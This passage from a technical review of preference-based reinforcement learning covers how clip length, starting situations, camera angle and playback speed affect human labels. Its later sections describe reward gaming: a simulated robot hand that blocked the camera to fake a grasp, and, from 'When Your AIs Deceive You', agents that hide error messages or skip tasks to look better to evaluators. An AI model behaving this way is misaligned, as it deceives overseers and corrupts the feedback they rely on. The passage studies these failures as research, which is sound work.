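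Training in regret did not carry over from the delivery task to a spaceship game. The researchers suspect fatigue was the cause. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than people trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to calculate the number. Yet they agreed more strongly with the rule they had learned. They may have found it natural to form a quick impression of regret but tiring to calculate it.

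In the wording test, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved people towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them towards regret. The researchers tried the decision-making question again in a version of the delivery task with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the change was not significant.

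These results come from small groups of nine or ten people, except for the results on displayed numbers, which come from groups of about 40. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor understanding or attention, including 33 of the 60 in the main wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

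Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always produce a better agent. People trained to count partial return did this much more consistently, but the reward functions learned from their labels often led to poor behaviour. The clips included too few runs that ended early at the destination. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 pairs of that kind with artificial labels.

### Clips that start in different situations

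Two clips that start in different places are harder to compare, even for an evaluator who tries to judge the agents' decisions. The evaluator has to work out how well an agent could have done from each starting point, then compare how far each agent fell short. A clip that starts near the goal can look impressive even if the agent does nothing useful.

People seem to correct for this only partly. Knox and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the delivery data, with separate weights for V(start), partial return and V(end). Under regret, the three weights would be equal in size, and the weight for V(start) would be negative. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32, so people gave the starting situation about half the weight that regret would give it.

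For example, suppose reaching the destination adds 50 to a van's score and each move subtracts 1. Van A starts 17 moves away and drives three moves straight towards the destination. Van B starts two moves away, moves further away, comes back and moves away again.

| | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting situation | 33 | 48 |
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
| Value of the final situation | 36 | 47 |
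| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Score with the fitted weights | 4.56 | 5.38 |

Van A made no mistakes, and van B wasted all three moves. Yet under the fitted weights, van B has a 69% chance of being preferred, because it ends close to the destination and evaluators do not fully allow for how close it was at the start. The weights are averages over many people and clips, so they may not hold for every pair this unequal. But if evaluators judge this way, agents will get favourable labels for being in good situations as well as for acting well.

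The problem disappears when both clips start in the same situation, because V(start) is then the same for both and cancels out, whatever weight evaluators give it. Evaluators need to compare only what happened in each clip and where each agent ended up.

Results from the control groups in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* hint that starting both clips in the same place helps. When the two clips started in different places, 55.9% of labels agreed with regret. In the later delivery experiments with fixed rules of movement, where both clips started in the same place, the figures were 68.8% and 69.9%. The later experiments also used a different question, recruitment site and selection of clips, so the shared start may explain only part of the gap. A shared start is easier to arrange in a simulator than with a real robot, because a simulator can return an agent to an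 exact earlier situation.

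## How long a clip should be

Even two clips that start in the same situation may be too short to show where their agents are heading. A longer clip is more likely to contain a diagnostic step and gives the evaluator more context, but it takes longer to watch, and one label has to cover more behaviour.

Designers also have to choose both the length of the clips that evaluators see and the length of the pieces of behaviour that the training algorithm scores when it updates the agent. These pieces can be as short as a single step. Findings about one length may not apply to the other.

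### What evaluators can judge in a second or two

Christiano and colleagues tried different clip lengths with human evaluators before settling on one to two seconds. Longer clips improved the reward model more per label but less per frame. With very short clips, evaluators needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clip length at which this linear relationship held.

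An invented example shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose an evaluator needs at least 3 seconds to take in any pair, and otherwise needs 2 seconds for each second of clip length:

| Clip length | Time per pair | Labels per hour | Behaviour shown on each side per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 10 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 30 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 600 | 30 minutes |

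Cutting the clips from 1.5 seconds to half a second saves no time and loses two-thirds of the behaviour. Doubling them to 3 seconds halves the number of labels without covering any more behaviour.

The rule uses an evaluator's time efficiently, but it does not test whether the labels are correct. An evaluator may quickly see that a character is standing on a platform and still have no idea what it is trying to do. This may have happened in Qbert, where the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. With artificial labels based on the game's score, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the score itself. But the researchers did only one training run with human labels, so the explanation is tentative.

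In the robot tasks, single frames did much worse than clips, and getting the same results with them would have taken many more comparisons. Human confusion cannot explain this gap, because the 700 labels used for each task were artificial. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

### Guessing what comes next

When a clip ends before the agent has finished, the evaluator may guess the rest. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) builds this guess into a model of how people compare clips. Its method trains an agent from preference labels without a reward model.

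In their model, an evaluator gives a clip of L steps this score:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) × (Q + ξ)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, up to the second-to-last. The discount γ gives later rewards less weight, so if γ is 0.9, a reward counts 0.9 times as much as it would one step earlier. Q is what the agent would earn on average from the last step onward if it kept behaving as it does now. The evaluator can only estimate Q, with an error ξ anywhere between −ν and ν. The scores then replace the partial returns in the Bradley–Terry formula.

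Unlike regret, the score does not assume the best possible continuation. In the model of Assmus and colleagues, if a robot has picked up a dirty cup and is about to throw it away, Q is low, and an evaluator who wrongly expects the robot to wash the cup makes a large error ξ. The model therefore allows for mistakes about an agent's goal, while partial return and regret do not.

Assmus and colleagues argue that their model is less demanding for evaluators than the regret model, because people need only predict what the agent they are watching will do, not work out the best possible behaviour. That is reasonable for an agent that behaves consistently, but a half-trained robot may be harder to predict than an expert one, particularly if the evaluator has seen only two seconds of its behaviour.

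They also prove that, if the estimates of Q are exact, learning from clips improves the agent in the same direction as learning from its full discounted return. The proof requires judgments of a clip to take into account what happens after it, so it does not cover evaluators who judge only what they see.

### The error bound

Assmus and colleagues then ask how clip length affects an estimate of the agent's performance, made by averaging the scores of many clips. If the evaluator watches N steps in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than:

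1/(1 − γ) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The term before the plus sign is sampling error. Longer clips use up the N steps faster, so the average includes fewer clips and is less reliable. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible discounted return when each reward is between 0 and 1, and ln(2/δ) grows as the required confidence rises.

The term after the plus sign comes from misjudging what follows the clip. It shrinks as clips get longer because the model discounts rewards more the further they are from the start of the clip.

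Take a discount of 0.9, an estimation error of up to 2, 100,000 observed steps and 95% confidence:

| Clip length in steps | Sampling error | Error about what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 2.000 | 2.061 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.775 | 0.967 |
| 20 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.542 |
| 40 | 0.384 | 0.033 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.607 | 0.000 | 0.607 |

Returns in this example cannot exceed 10, so an error bound of 2.06 at a length of 1 step is large. The bound falls to 0.42 at 40 steps and rises to 0.61 at 100. It is lowest at 36 steps, but any length from about 30 to 45 gives nearly the same result.

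The best clip length depends on the number of observed steps and the size of the evaluator's error. It rises from 23 steps when 10,000 are observed to 49 when a million are, because observing more steps leaves enough clips for a reliable average even when each clip is long. If the evaluator's error is at most 0.5 instead of 2, the best length for 100,000 observed steps drops to about 21. If the evaluator makes no error, single-step clips are best.

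A longer horizon strongly affects the best clip length. With a discount of 0.99, returns can be ten times as large. If the evaluator's error is also ten times as large, the best length for 100,000 steps is about 230.

The analysis treats ν as the same for every clip length, which limits how well it applies to human evaluators, because people learn what an agent is doing by watching it. Someone who sees one step of a reach may make a much larger error in predicting the agent's future behaviour than someone who sees 40 steps, which would favour longer clips. But if a clip shows only the part that two routes share, doubling its length might leave the evaluator just as uncertain.

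The analysis also measures effort by steps watched. Single-step clips would turn 100,000 steps into 50,000 pairs, and an evaluator who needed 3 seconds per pair would take about 42 hours. The same steps in 40-step clips would make only 1,250 pairs.

Finally, the error about the future shrinks as the clip gets longer only because of the discount. A person who wants the cup washed may value the washing equally whether it comes 5 or 50 steps after the clip begins. A longer clip helps that person by showing what the robot does with the cup, and it may not help if it ends before the robot reaches the sink.

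### Tests with simulated evaluators

Assmus and colleagues tested clip length on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, in runs of 1,000 steps. They tried clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 training runs for each combination. The best length rose with the budget, as the bound predicts.

They also compared SP3O with three methods that learn from pairs of whole runs. They tried clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps, and on each of three simulated robots, SP3O with at least one of these lengths beat all three methods on the longest runs. This result doesn't require the same length to win on every robot, so a designer who had to pick one in advance might do less well.

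A program calculated each preference from the true rewards, without human participants. It estimated future rewards by adding up those that followed in the recorded run, so the estimate could be wrong if that run was unusually lucky or unlucky. But the program could not confuse a reach for the cup with a reach for the plate.

The program also answered far more questions than people could. For every update of the agent, SP3O received as many steps as there are in 45 pairs of whole runs, which makes 2,250 pairs of clips if runs last 1,000 steps and clips last 20. The program gave 50 answers for each pair so that the system could estimate the strength of each preference. Over 100 updates, that is about 11 million answers, compared with the 5,500 human labels per game that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari.

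Assmus and colleagues also used SP3O to make a language model's writing less toxic. They split each continuation of a prompt into sentences, paired the sentences at random and used an automatic toxicity detector to pick the less toxic one in each pair. They discarded pairs whose toxicity scores differed by less than 0.05.

SP3O did consistently better than one method that compared whole continuations and about as well as another. When the researchers raised the maximum continuation from 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to 128 and 256, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods slowed down. Longer continuations contain more sentences, so they gave SP3O more pairs to learn from.

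A detector can often recognise an insult from one sentence, much as people can judge warmth from a short stretch of conversation. One sentence would be less useful for judging whether an argument reaches the right conclusion. The detector also did not estimate what came after each sentence, so this experiment did not test the part of the model that deals with the future.

### When longer clips help artificial evaluators

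Knox and colleagues also ran their artificial-label tests with clips of 1 to 20 steps. Each preference model again learned from labels it had produced. The table shows the correlation between clip length and performance, where 1 means performance always rose with length and 0 means no relationship.

| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without random mistakes | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Labels with random mistakes | 0.51 | 0.47 |

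All the relationships except the one scored at 0.25 were statistically significant, but the scale measures only how consistently performance improved, not by how much. For partial return, the improvement was large when the labels contained no mistakes and smaller when they did. For regret, it was minor at most. At 20 steps, the two models performed similarly when the labels contained no mistakes.

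The difference makes sense because regret already reflects where each action leads, while partial return captures an action's consequences only if the clip is long enough to include them. But the artificial evaluator used the exact regret of every clip, even those with a single step. A person may need several steps to see whether a move was a mistake, so longer clips could still help people who judge by regret.

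Knox and colleagues used the same number of labels at every clip length, so the longer clips showed more behaviour in total. The bound in *SP3O* instead keeps the number of observed steps the same. This is one reason longer clips can look better in one analysis than in the other. Christiano and colleagues similarly found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

Single-step clips have another weakness when evaluators count partial return. The labels are the same however much the evaluator discounts later rewards, so they can't reveal the discount, even though it can change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or 2 points three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.46 and the agent should wait, but with a factor of 0.7, it is worth 0.69 and the agent should take the 1 point now.

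Knox and colleagues did collect labels from people, but every clip those people saw was three moves long.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down and totals

Theoretical work on judging clips one at a time gives a different reason to keep them short. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each run into equal segments and considers two kinds of feedback on each segment: a thumbs up or down, or its total reward reported with some random error.

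With thumbs up or down, the probability of a thumbs up rises with the segment's total reward, but it levels off near 100%. Suppose a better agent earns 10 points over a 100-step run and a weaker one earns 8, both at a steady rate. The table shows how often each would get a thumbs up:

| Segments per run | Better agent | Weaker agent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.966% | 0.03 |
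| 10 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 52.5% | 52.0% | 0.5 |

An evaluator who judges whole runs would approve of nearly all of them, so the agents would be almost impossible to tell apart. Dividing each run into ten clips makes the difference between the agents much clearer.

Du and colleagues measure how much reward the agent misses while it learns. Their bound on this loss contains the factor exp(H × r / 2m), where H is the length of the run, r is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of segments. If r is 0.1 in the example, the factor is 148 for a single segment, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. They also prove that, for every algorithm, the loss in some tasks contains a factor nearly this large.

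Du and colleagues conclude that more segments greatly speed up learning from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the gain has a limit. With 100 segments in the example, every answer is close to a coin toss, so telling the agents apart takes about eight times as many runs as with ten segments, even though each run produces ten times as many answers. The lower limit they prove also includes the square root of m (the number of segments), which outweighs the exponential factor once segments are short enough.

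When the evaluator reports totals instead, the number of segments makes little difference to the best achievable result. The random errors in the individual steps add up along with the rewards, so one total for 100 steps is about as informative as ten totals for 10 steps each.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend these results to tasks with too many situations to list in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each run when the feedback is a thumbs up or down. Segments of equal length give the best bound, because an unusually long segment is likely to produce a nearly certain answer, which carries little information.

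Event boundaries may still be useful places to cut. The evaluator in the theory answers according to the true total reward and understands a segment equally well wherever it begins, but a person may find a clip harder to understand if it shows the second half of one action and the first half of another.

Preference labels avoid some of the problem with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because rewards that both clips share cancel out. But two long clips can still differ so much that one is obviously better. The label then shows almost nothing about how much better it is, whereas labels on several pairs of shorter clips might reveal which parts made the difference.

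### The length the algorithm uses

Most systems train the agent with scores for single steps, although the labels do not determine how to divide a clip's score among its steps. In PAWS, Taranovic and colleagues avoid this problem by training the agent on whole segments. The agent learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those from high-scoring segments and equal weight to every step within a segment.

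To isolate the length used at this stage, Taranovic and colleagues trained one scoring function on 500 artificial labels for 64-step clips. They then cut the recorded behaviour into shorter pieces for training the agent, without changing any labels. The results are averages over ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window:

| Length of the pieces used for training the agent | Success rate |
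|---|---|
| 64 steps | 78.2% |
| 32 steps | 75.8% |
| 16 steps | 69.9% |
| 8 steps | 64.3% |

In another comparison, the same kind of scoring function led to a success rate of 63% with single steps, so 8-step pieces were hardly better. The labels were the same throughout, so the drop was not caused by what an evaluator could see.

In a separate experiment, Taranovic and colleagues changed the length of the labelled clips. When the algorithm trained the agent one step at a time, success fell sharply as the clips grew from 1 step to about 16 and stayed low for longer clips. When the algorithm used whole segments, success was much more stable. A designer who lengthens clips to help evaluators may therefore get a worse agent unless the algorithm changes too.

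These results partly reflect how the researchers made their data. They recorded four versions of each agent, from poor to expert, so the actions within a clip tended to be of similar quality. Giving every step equal weight works well for such clips, but Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when a clip mixes good and bad actions, for example when a robot reaches neatly for a cup and then drops it.

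The labels in both length experiments came from the expert agent's own action probabilities. Ten people labelled clips for two of the tasks, and PAWS also did well with their labels, but the researchers did not vary the length of those clips.

### Labelling videos one second at a time

Research on generated video provides evidence from human evaluators, though they judged pictures, not agents. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trained a system that makes five-second videos from written descriptions. They created each pair of videos by adding different noise to two copies of the same real video and having the system remove it. The two results had similar movements but different details, so evaluators could compare them second by second.

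In more than 60% of pairs, each video was better than the other in at least one second, which a single label would have hidden. Labelling each second separately also left fewer pairs unusable because of ties. Over 80% of pairs had a clear winner in at least one second, but only about a third had one when evaluators judged whole videos.

Wu and colleagues spent about as much human time labelling 10,000 pairs of clips second by second as they did labelling 30,000 pairs with each clip judged as a whole, so giving a pair five labels took about three times as long as giving it one. Training with the detailed labels raised visual quality from 0.341 to 0.376 on a standard measure.

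The improvement came from knowing which seconds were better, and people did not seem to judge the shorter parts more accurately. When Wu and colleagues combined the labels for each pair by majority vote and trained on the result, visual quality was 0.342, almost the same as with labels for whole videos.

AI evaluators, by contrast, were much better with short parts. The table shows how often three methods agreed with human labels:

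| AI evaluator | One-second parts | Five-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward, a model trained to judge videos | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3, a general model from OpenAI | 70.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT o3, with a majority vote over the parts | 70.0% | 70.6% |

GPT o3 did little better than guessing on whole videos, but it did much better when the videos were split into clips. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better with five-second clips.

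More labels help only if they are accurate enough. When Wu and colleagues halved the number of labels, visual quality fell to 0.305. When they kept all the labels but reversed 40% of those that named a winner, it fell to 0.250. Dividing clips into shorter parts to get more labels could therefore do more harm than good if evaluators misread many of the parts.

That risk is greater with agents. A robot's movement may be good or bad only because of where it leads, whereas an evaluator can tell that a distorted hand is a flaw without knowing what the person in the video will do next. The videos in each pair also showed matching events, while two clips from different runs of an agent may have little in common.

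Majority voting works for visual flaws because every second counts towards the quality of the video. But if a robot reaches smoothly for the wrong object over five seconds, an evaluator may approve of the first four seconds and recognise the mistake only in the fifth. The vote would then be 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal.

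## Camera position, hidden events and playback speed

A clip can include the decisive moment without showing it clearly. In 2017, OpenAI tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, but the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on screen, so evaluators approved it and training reinforced the behaviour.

The trick worked because a camera image shows sideways movement well and depth badly. Suppose a hand 10 cm wide is 100 cm from the camera. Moving it 10 cm sideways shifts its image by the hand's full width, but moving it 10 cm towards the camera only enlarges the image by 11% (100/90). The hand also hides the gap between itself and the object, which would otherwise reveal the trick.

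The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. But someone first had to notice the problem, and they could not have done so from the labels alone.

### Legibility depends on the viewpoint

The usual formula for legible motion assumes that the observer always knows exactly where the robot is. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) instead apply it to the observer's view, by projecting the robot's path and the possible goals onto a flat image and calculating how efficient the path looks there.

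The two-goal example shows how much this can matter. The agent starts at (0, 0), and its goal is either (3, 4), on the right, or (−3, 4), on the left. Suppose a distant camera is off to the left and 9° above the ground, an angle that Nikolaidis and colleagues used in one of their tests. The goals are then nearly in line with each other, and the right-hand one appears slightly higher because it is further away. The table gives the probability of the right-hand goal after a step of one unit, again using path length as the cost:

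| Step | Camera directly above | Camera on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways to the right | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Straight up into the air | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The sideways step is almost invisible from the left because it leads away from the camera. A step upwards is more informative from there because it looks like a move towards the higher goal, but it reveals nothing from above. Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner likewise exaggerated the motion upwards instead of sideways for a side view, without making the motion less efficient.

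A test of this used videos of a moving dot filmed from the side and yielded 196 usable responses. People guessed the dot's goal at three pauses and rated their confidence, and early correct guesses counted most towards a path's score. The path planned for the side view scored higher than the one planned for an all-seeing observer (p = 0.04), but the difference was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Scores for both paths fell at the last pause, when the dot had begun to move down towards its goal, and several people thought it was changing goals.

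People identified the goal of a simulated robot arm, seen from two angles, 44% of the time when the planner accounted for their viewpoint and 20% when it did not. If there were only two objects to choose from, as in the paper's other examples, even 44% is below the 50% expected from guessing. For some views, changing the arm's motion may not be enough to make its goal clear.

Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that their method could work in reverse, by keeping the motion fixed and searching for the best viewpoint. This suits clip evaluation better than changing the motion, because evaluators are supposed to judge what the agent did, and a simulator can show the same run from any angle.

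### Behaviour behind an obstacle

Nikolaidis and colleagues also model what observers infer when something blocks their view. While the robot is hidden, the observer knows where it disappeared and how long ago, and considers all the places it could have reached, giving more weight to efficient routes. Once it reappears, the probability of each goal depends on where the robot started and where it is now, not on the route it took while hidden.

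In the test, a dot crossed a grey area that hid it except at one small window. Only one of the two paths passed the window. The 94 participants did about equally well with both paths before the dot entered the grey area and after it came out. While the dot was crossing the area, those who had the chance to see it through the window did better. Over the whole video, the difference was about 0.55 standard deviations (p = 0.01).

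A hidden part of a robot's route may be irrelevant to its goal but still matter for a preference label. If the robot knocks over a vase behind a cupboard, an evaluator who assumes that nothing unusual happened there will rate its behaviour too highly.

An agent can also plan around what the observer will see. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes a planner that has access to what the observer sees at each step and estimates what the observer believes. It can choose a route because the observer will be able to see it, and it can handle goals that change along the way. The tests used benchmark planning problems and a mathematical model of an observer who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a real evaluator could draw different conclusions.

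### Whom the camera shows

Even when viewers can see what happened, the camera's position can affect how intentional an action seems. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared footage from cameras worn by police officers with footage from cameras that filmed the officers from outside, such as dashboard cameras. In the first experiment, which used real police incidents, 250 participants rated the officers' actions as less intentional in the body-camera footage (5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale).

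In two further experiments, both kinds of camera recorded staged scenes of one person bumping into another. Ratings of intent were again lower for the body camera, at 2.66 against 3.25 with male actors and 2.79 against 3.58 with female actors.

The main reason seems to be that a body camera shows little of the person wearing it. In another experiment, 308 people watched somebody do obviously deliberate things, such as tipping over a cup:

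| View | Average rating of intent |
|---|---|
| Body camera, wearer not visible | 4.97 |
| Body camera, arms or feet visible | 6.46 |
| Outside camera | 6.40 |

The first view differs from the other two by about one standard deviation, which is large. Since the acts were deliberate, the lowest ratings were also the least accurate. In a follow-up, adding the wearer's name and photograph made almost no difference, so viewers may need to see the body move. Turner and colleagues also tested whether body-camera viewers were taking the wearer's side, but found no support for this in two experiments.

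Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between camera type and judged intent was 0.30. *Look there! The effect of perspective, attention, and instructions* reports a consistent result in its first study.

Lower ratings of intent did not always come with more lenient decisions. Turner and colleagues asked 203 potential jurors about an incident in which a startled driver crashed after an officer knocked on the car window. Those who only read a report gave the lowest ratings of intent, yet 73% of them would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 49% of those who also saw body-camera footage. So a camera that changes how purposeful an agent looks may not change preference labels in the same direction.

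Research on filmed confessions has found a similar effect of visibility. Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002), in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, showed 205 people a reconstruction of a real manslaughter trial. Two cameras filmed the same performance of the confession at once. When the camera faced the suspect, 31% of viewers voted to convict, compared with 15% when it showed the suspect and the detective equally. Similar shares judged the confession voluntary.

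Some participants heard the judge warn them not to let the camera angle influence them. The warnings had no significant effect, but with only 14 to 32 people in each combination of warning and camera, the study could have missed a partial benefit. In an earlier experiment, telling people they would have to justify their judgement to a real judge made them watch more carefully but did not remove the bias.

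In a second study, with 42 adults, pointing the camera at the detective lowered the conviction rate by 35 percentage points compared with showing the detective and suspect equally. Lassiter and colleagues also describe a study based on the case of Peter Reilly, who confessed to killing his mother and was later cleared. Viewers judged that case more accurately when the camera faced the interrogator, because they could see the pressure on Reilly. This view might be less helpful if nobody had pressured the suspect.

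All these experiments filmed people, so they are only indirect evidence about clips of artificial agents. They suggest two problems to test for. A camera on a robot's wrist may make the robot's actions look less purposeful because it shows little of the arm. A camera that follows the robot closely may leave out the obstacles and people the robot is responding to, so evaluators may attribute a forced detour to the robot's goal.

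### Slow motion

Playback speed can also change judgments of intent. *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments in which 1,610 people watched surveillance footage of a real murder or violent contact in American football. Viewers judged the actions to be more intentional in slow motion than at normal speed.

The researchers also simulated juries by grouping participants' answers. According to the University of Virginia, juries of slow-motion viewers were more than three times as likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder. A small effect on each juror can produce a ratio this large because all 12 must agree. If jurors decide independently, raising each one's chance of voting for murder by 10% (say, from 80% to 88%) roughly triples the chance of a unanimous murder verdict, since 1.1¹² is about 3.1.

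Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* explains that people who watched in slow motion felt the attacker had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw both versions were still just under twice as likely to vote for first-degree murder.

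Studies of football referees have produced mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees chose harsher penalties in slow motion, most clearly for high-impact tackles. But Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found no consistent bias among 80 elite English officials who judged 60 incidents. The officials called 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, which was not a significant difference. Slow motion did make them judge red-card offences more severely and yellow-card offences less severely. Their judgements did not differ significantly between wide and close views.

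Mather and Breivik's clips all lasted six seconds, so the quarter-speed versions covered only 1.5 seconds of play, centred on the incident, while the normal-speed versions also showed the build-up and aftermath. They also tested expert referees on many incidents, whereas Caruso and colleagues showed ordinary viewers a few violent scenes. Either difference could explain why the two studies disagree.

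None of this research shows how playback speed affects judgements of robots. If the bias carries over, a random lurch by a half-trained robot could look deliberate in slow motion. Designers may be more tempted to speed clips up than to slow them down, so that evaluators can see more behaviour in the same time. *Time and video speed perception* (2025) notes that a five-second clip at double speed covers ten seconds of action, but it is unclear whether viewers make this conversion.

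### What training does with a partial view

Evaluators have to label a clip even if they cannot see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from such labels. In their model, a run of behaviour s produces an observation o, such as a video or a text log. The evaluator has a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that run s′ produced o. The evaluator scores the observation by averaging the return G over the possible runs.

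The training system does not know that the evaluator's view is incomplete, so it treats this average as the true return. If each run always produces the same observation, unlimited labels will teach it the *observation return*, up to a constant that makes no difference to behaviour:

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

The agent then learns to make its runs look as good as possible to the evaluator. Lang and Forré's later work, which includes the example of an unseen crash, applies the same idea to individual features of behaviour.

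The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. *Overestimation* is the amount by which the observation return exceeds the true return, and *underestimation* is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, by comparison with the agent that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained agent causes more overestimation on average and achieves a higher observation return.
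- *Overjustification* means that it causes less underestimation on average but achieves a lower true return. It gives up something valuable to show the evaluator how well it is doing.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. The robot hand's behaviour counts as deceptive inflation if it looked better to evaluators than an honest attempt would have, whether or not the agent represented the evaluators' beliefs.

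Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur if training produces an agent that is best by observation return but not by true return, and the truly best agent is not also best by observation return. The trained agent then has a higher observation return and a lower true return than the truly best agent, so its average observation return minus its average true return is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so overestimation must be higher for the trained agent, underestimation must be lower, or both.

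### The installation log

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. Suppose the agent has installed one program and can now skip a second, try to install it normally, or try with error messages switched off. An attempt works half the time. In this invented scoring, a success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0.

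If the second program does not appear in the log, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. They therefore score the program's absence at 0.1 × (−4), or −0.4.

| Choice | Average true return | Average observation return |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −0.4 |
| Try and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Try and hide errors | 1 | 2.8 |

Training favours hiding errors, even though showing them is better. The evaluator's 10% suspicion is far too low for an agent that hides every error. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the average observation return would equal the average true return. In this example, a suspicion above 50% would make showing errors look better than hiding them.

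More suspicion does not always help, though. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the normal log reports only errors, so silence could mean either that the installation worked or that the agent skipped it. The agent can also produce a long log that confirms a success but wastes the evaluator's time. With the same values as before, and a cost of 1 for reading the long log after a success, the averages are:

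| Choice | True return | Observation return if the evaluator thinks silence means success 10% of the time | The same, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Try with the normal log | 2 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| Try with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent learns to produce long logs if the evaluator is doubtful, which is called overjustification, and to skip the installation but still get credit for it if the evaluator is trusting. No level of trust teaches the agent the best choice, which is to install with a normal log, because skipping always produces a silent log, while trying to install sometimes produces an error.

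### Modelling the evaluator's view

If designers know what the evaluator sees and believes, they can fit the reward model to those beliefs instead of assuming a full view. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited labels then determine the true return except for a constant and an *ambiguity*, which consists of all reward changes that would leave every label the same.

Some ambiguity remains when the agent can hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the labels determine only an average value for the two cases. Suppose the evaluator sees a success and thinks there is a 90% chance that messages were on. A value of 6 for both cases fits the labels, but so does 5 with messages on and 15 with them off, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 is also 6. The second set of values would reward the agent for hiding errors, and more labels could not rule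 it out.

The ambiguity disappears in the example with the long log. The evaluator still cannot tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but returns have to be sums of rewards for individual situations. Any change to those rewards that altered the returns would also change at least one label, so the labels are enough to recover the true return.

Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these tasks with an artificial evaluator. Ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, but training that accounted for the evaluator's partial view produced it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the labels would leave it uncertain which behaviour was best.

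They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. But a realistic model would be hard to build, because people's beliefs differ and nobody imagines every detail of what they cannot see. When ambiguity remains, a reward function that fits the labels perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training.

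They also mention combining many quick judgements based on partial views with a few more laborious ones based on full views. For video clips, this could mean showing some runs from several angles or giving evaluators measurements from the simulator. A second camera at the side of the robot hand would have shown the gap between the hand and the object, without anyone having to model evaluators' beliefs.

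## Long-term goals that clip labels can and cannot convey

A second camera can show what the first one missed during a clip, but not what happened before the clip began or what will happen after it ends. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants the agent to do.

Progress toward some goals, such as running as fast as possible, adds up step by step. Other goals depend on what happened earlier. If an agent has to fetch a key and then open a door, reaching the door without the key achieves nothing. Still others, such as winning a game of chess or giving advice that turns out well, depend on an outcome that comes late. Many tasks combine these features. A robot that has to heat a mug and then put it on a table must do both in order, and only the end of the run shows whether it succeeded.

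### Running speed

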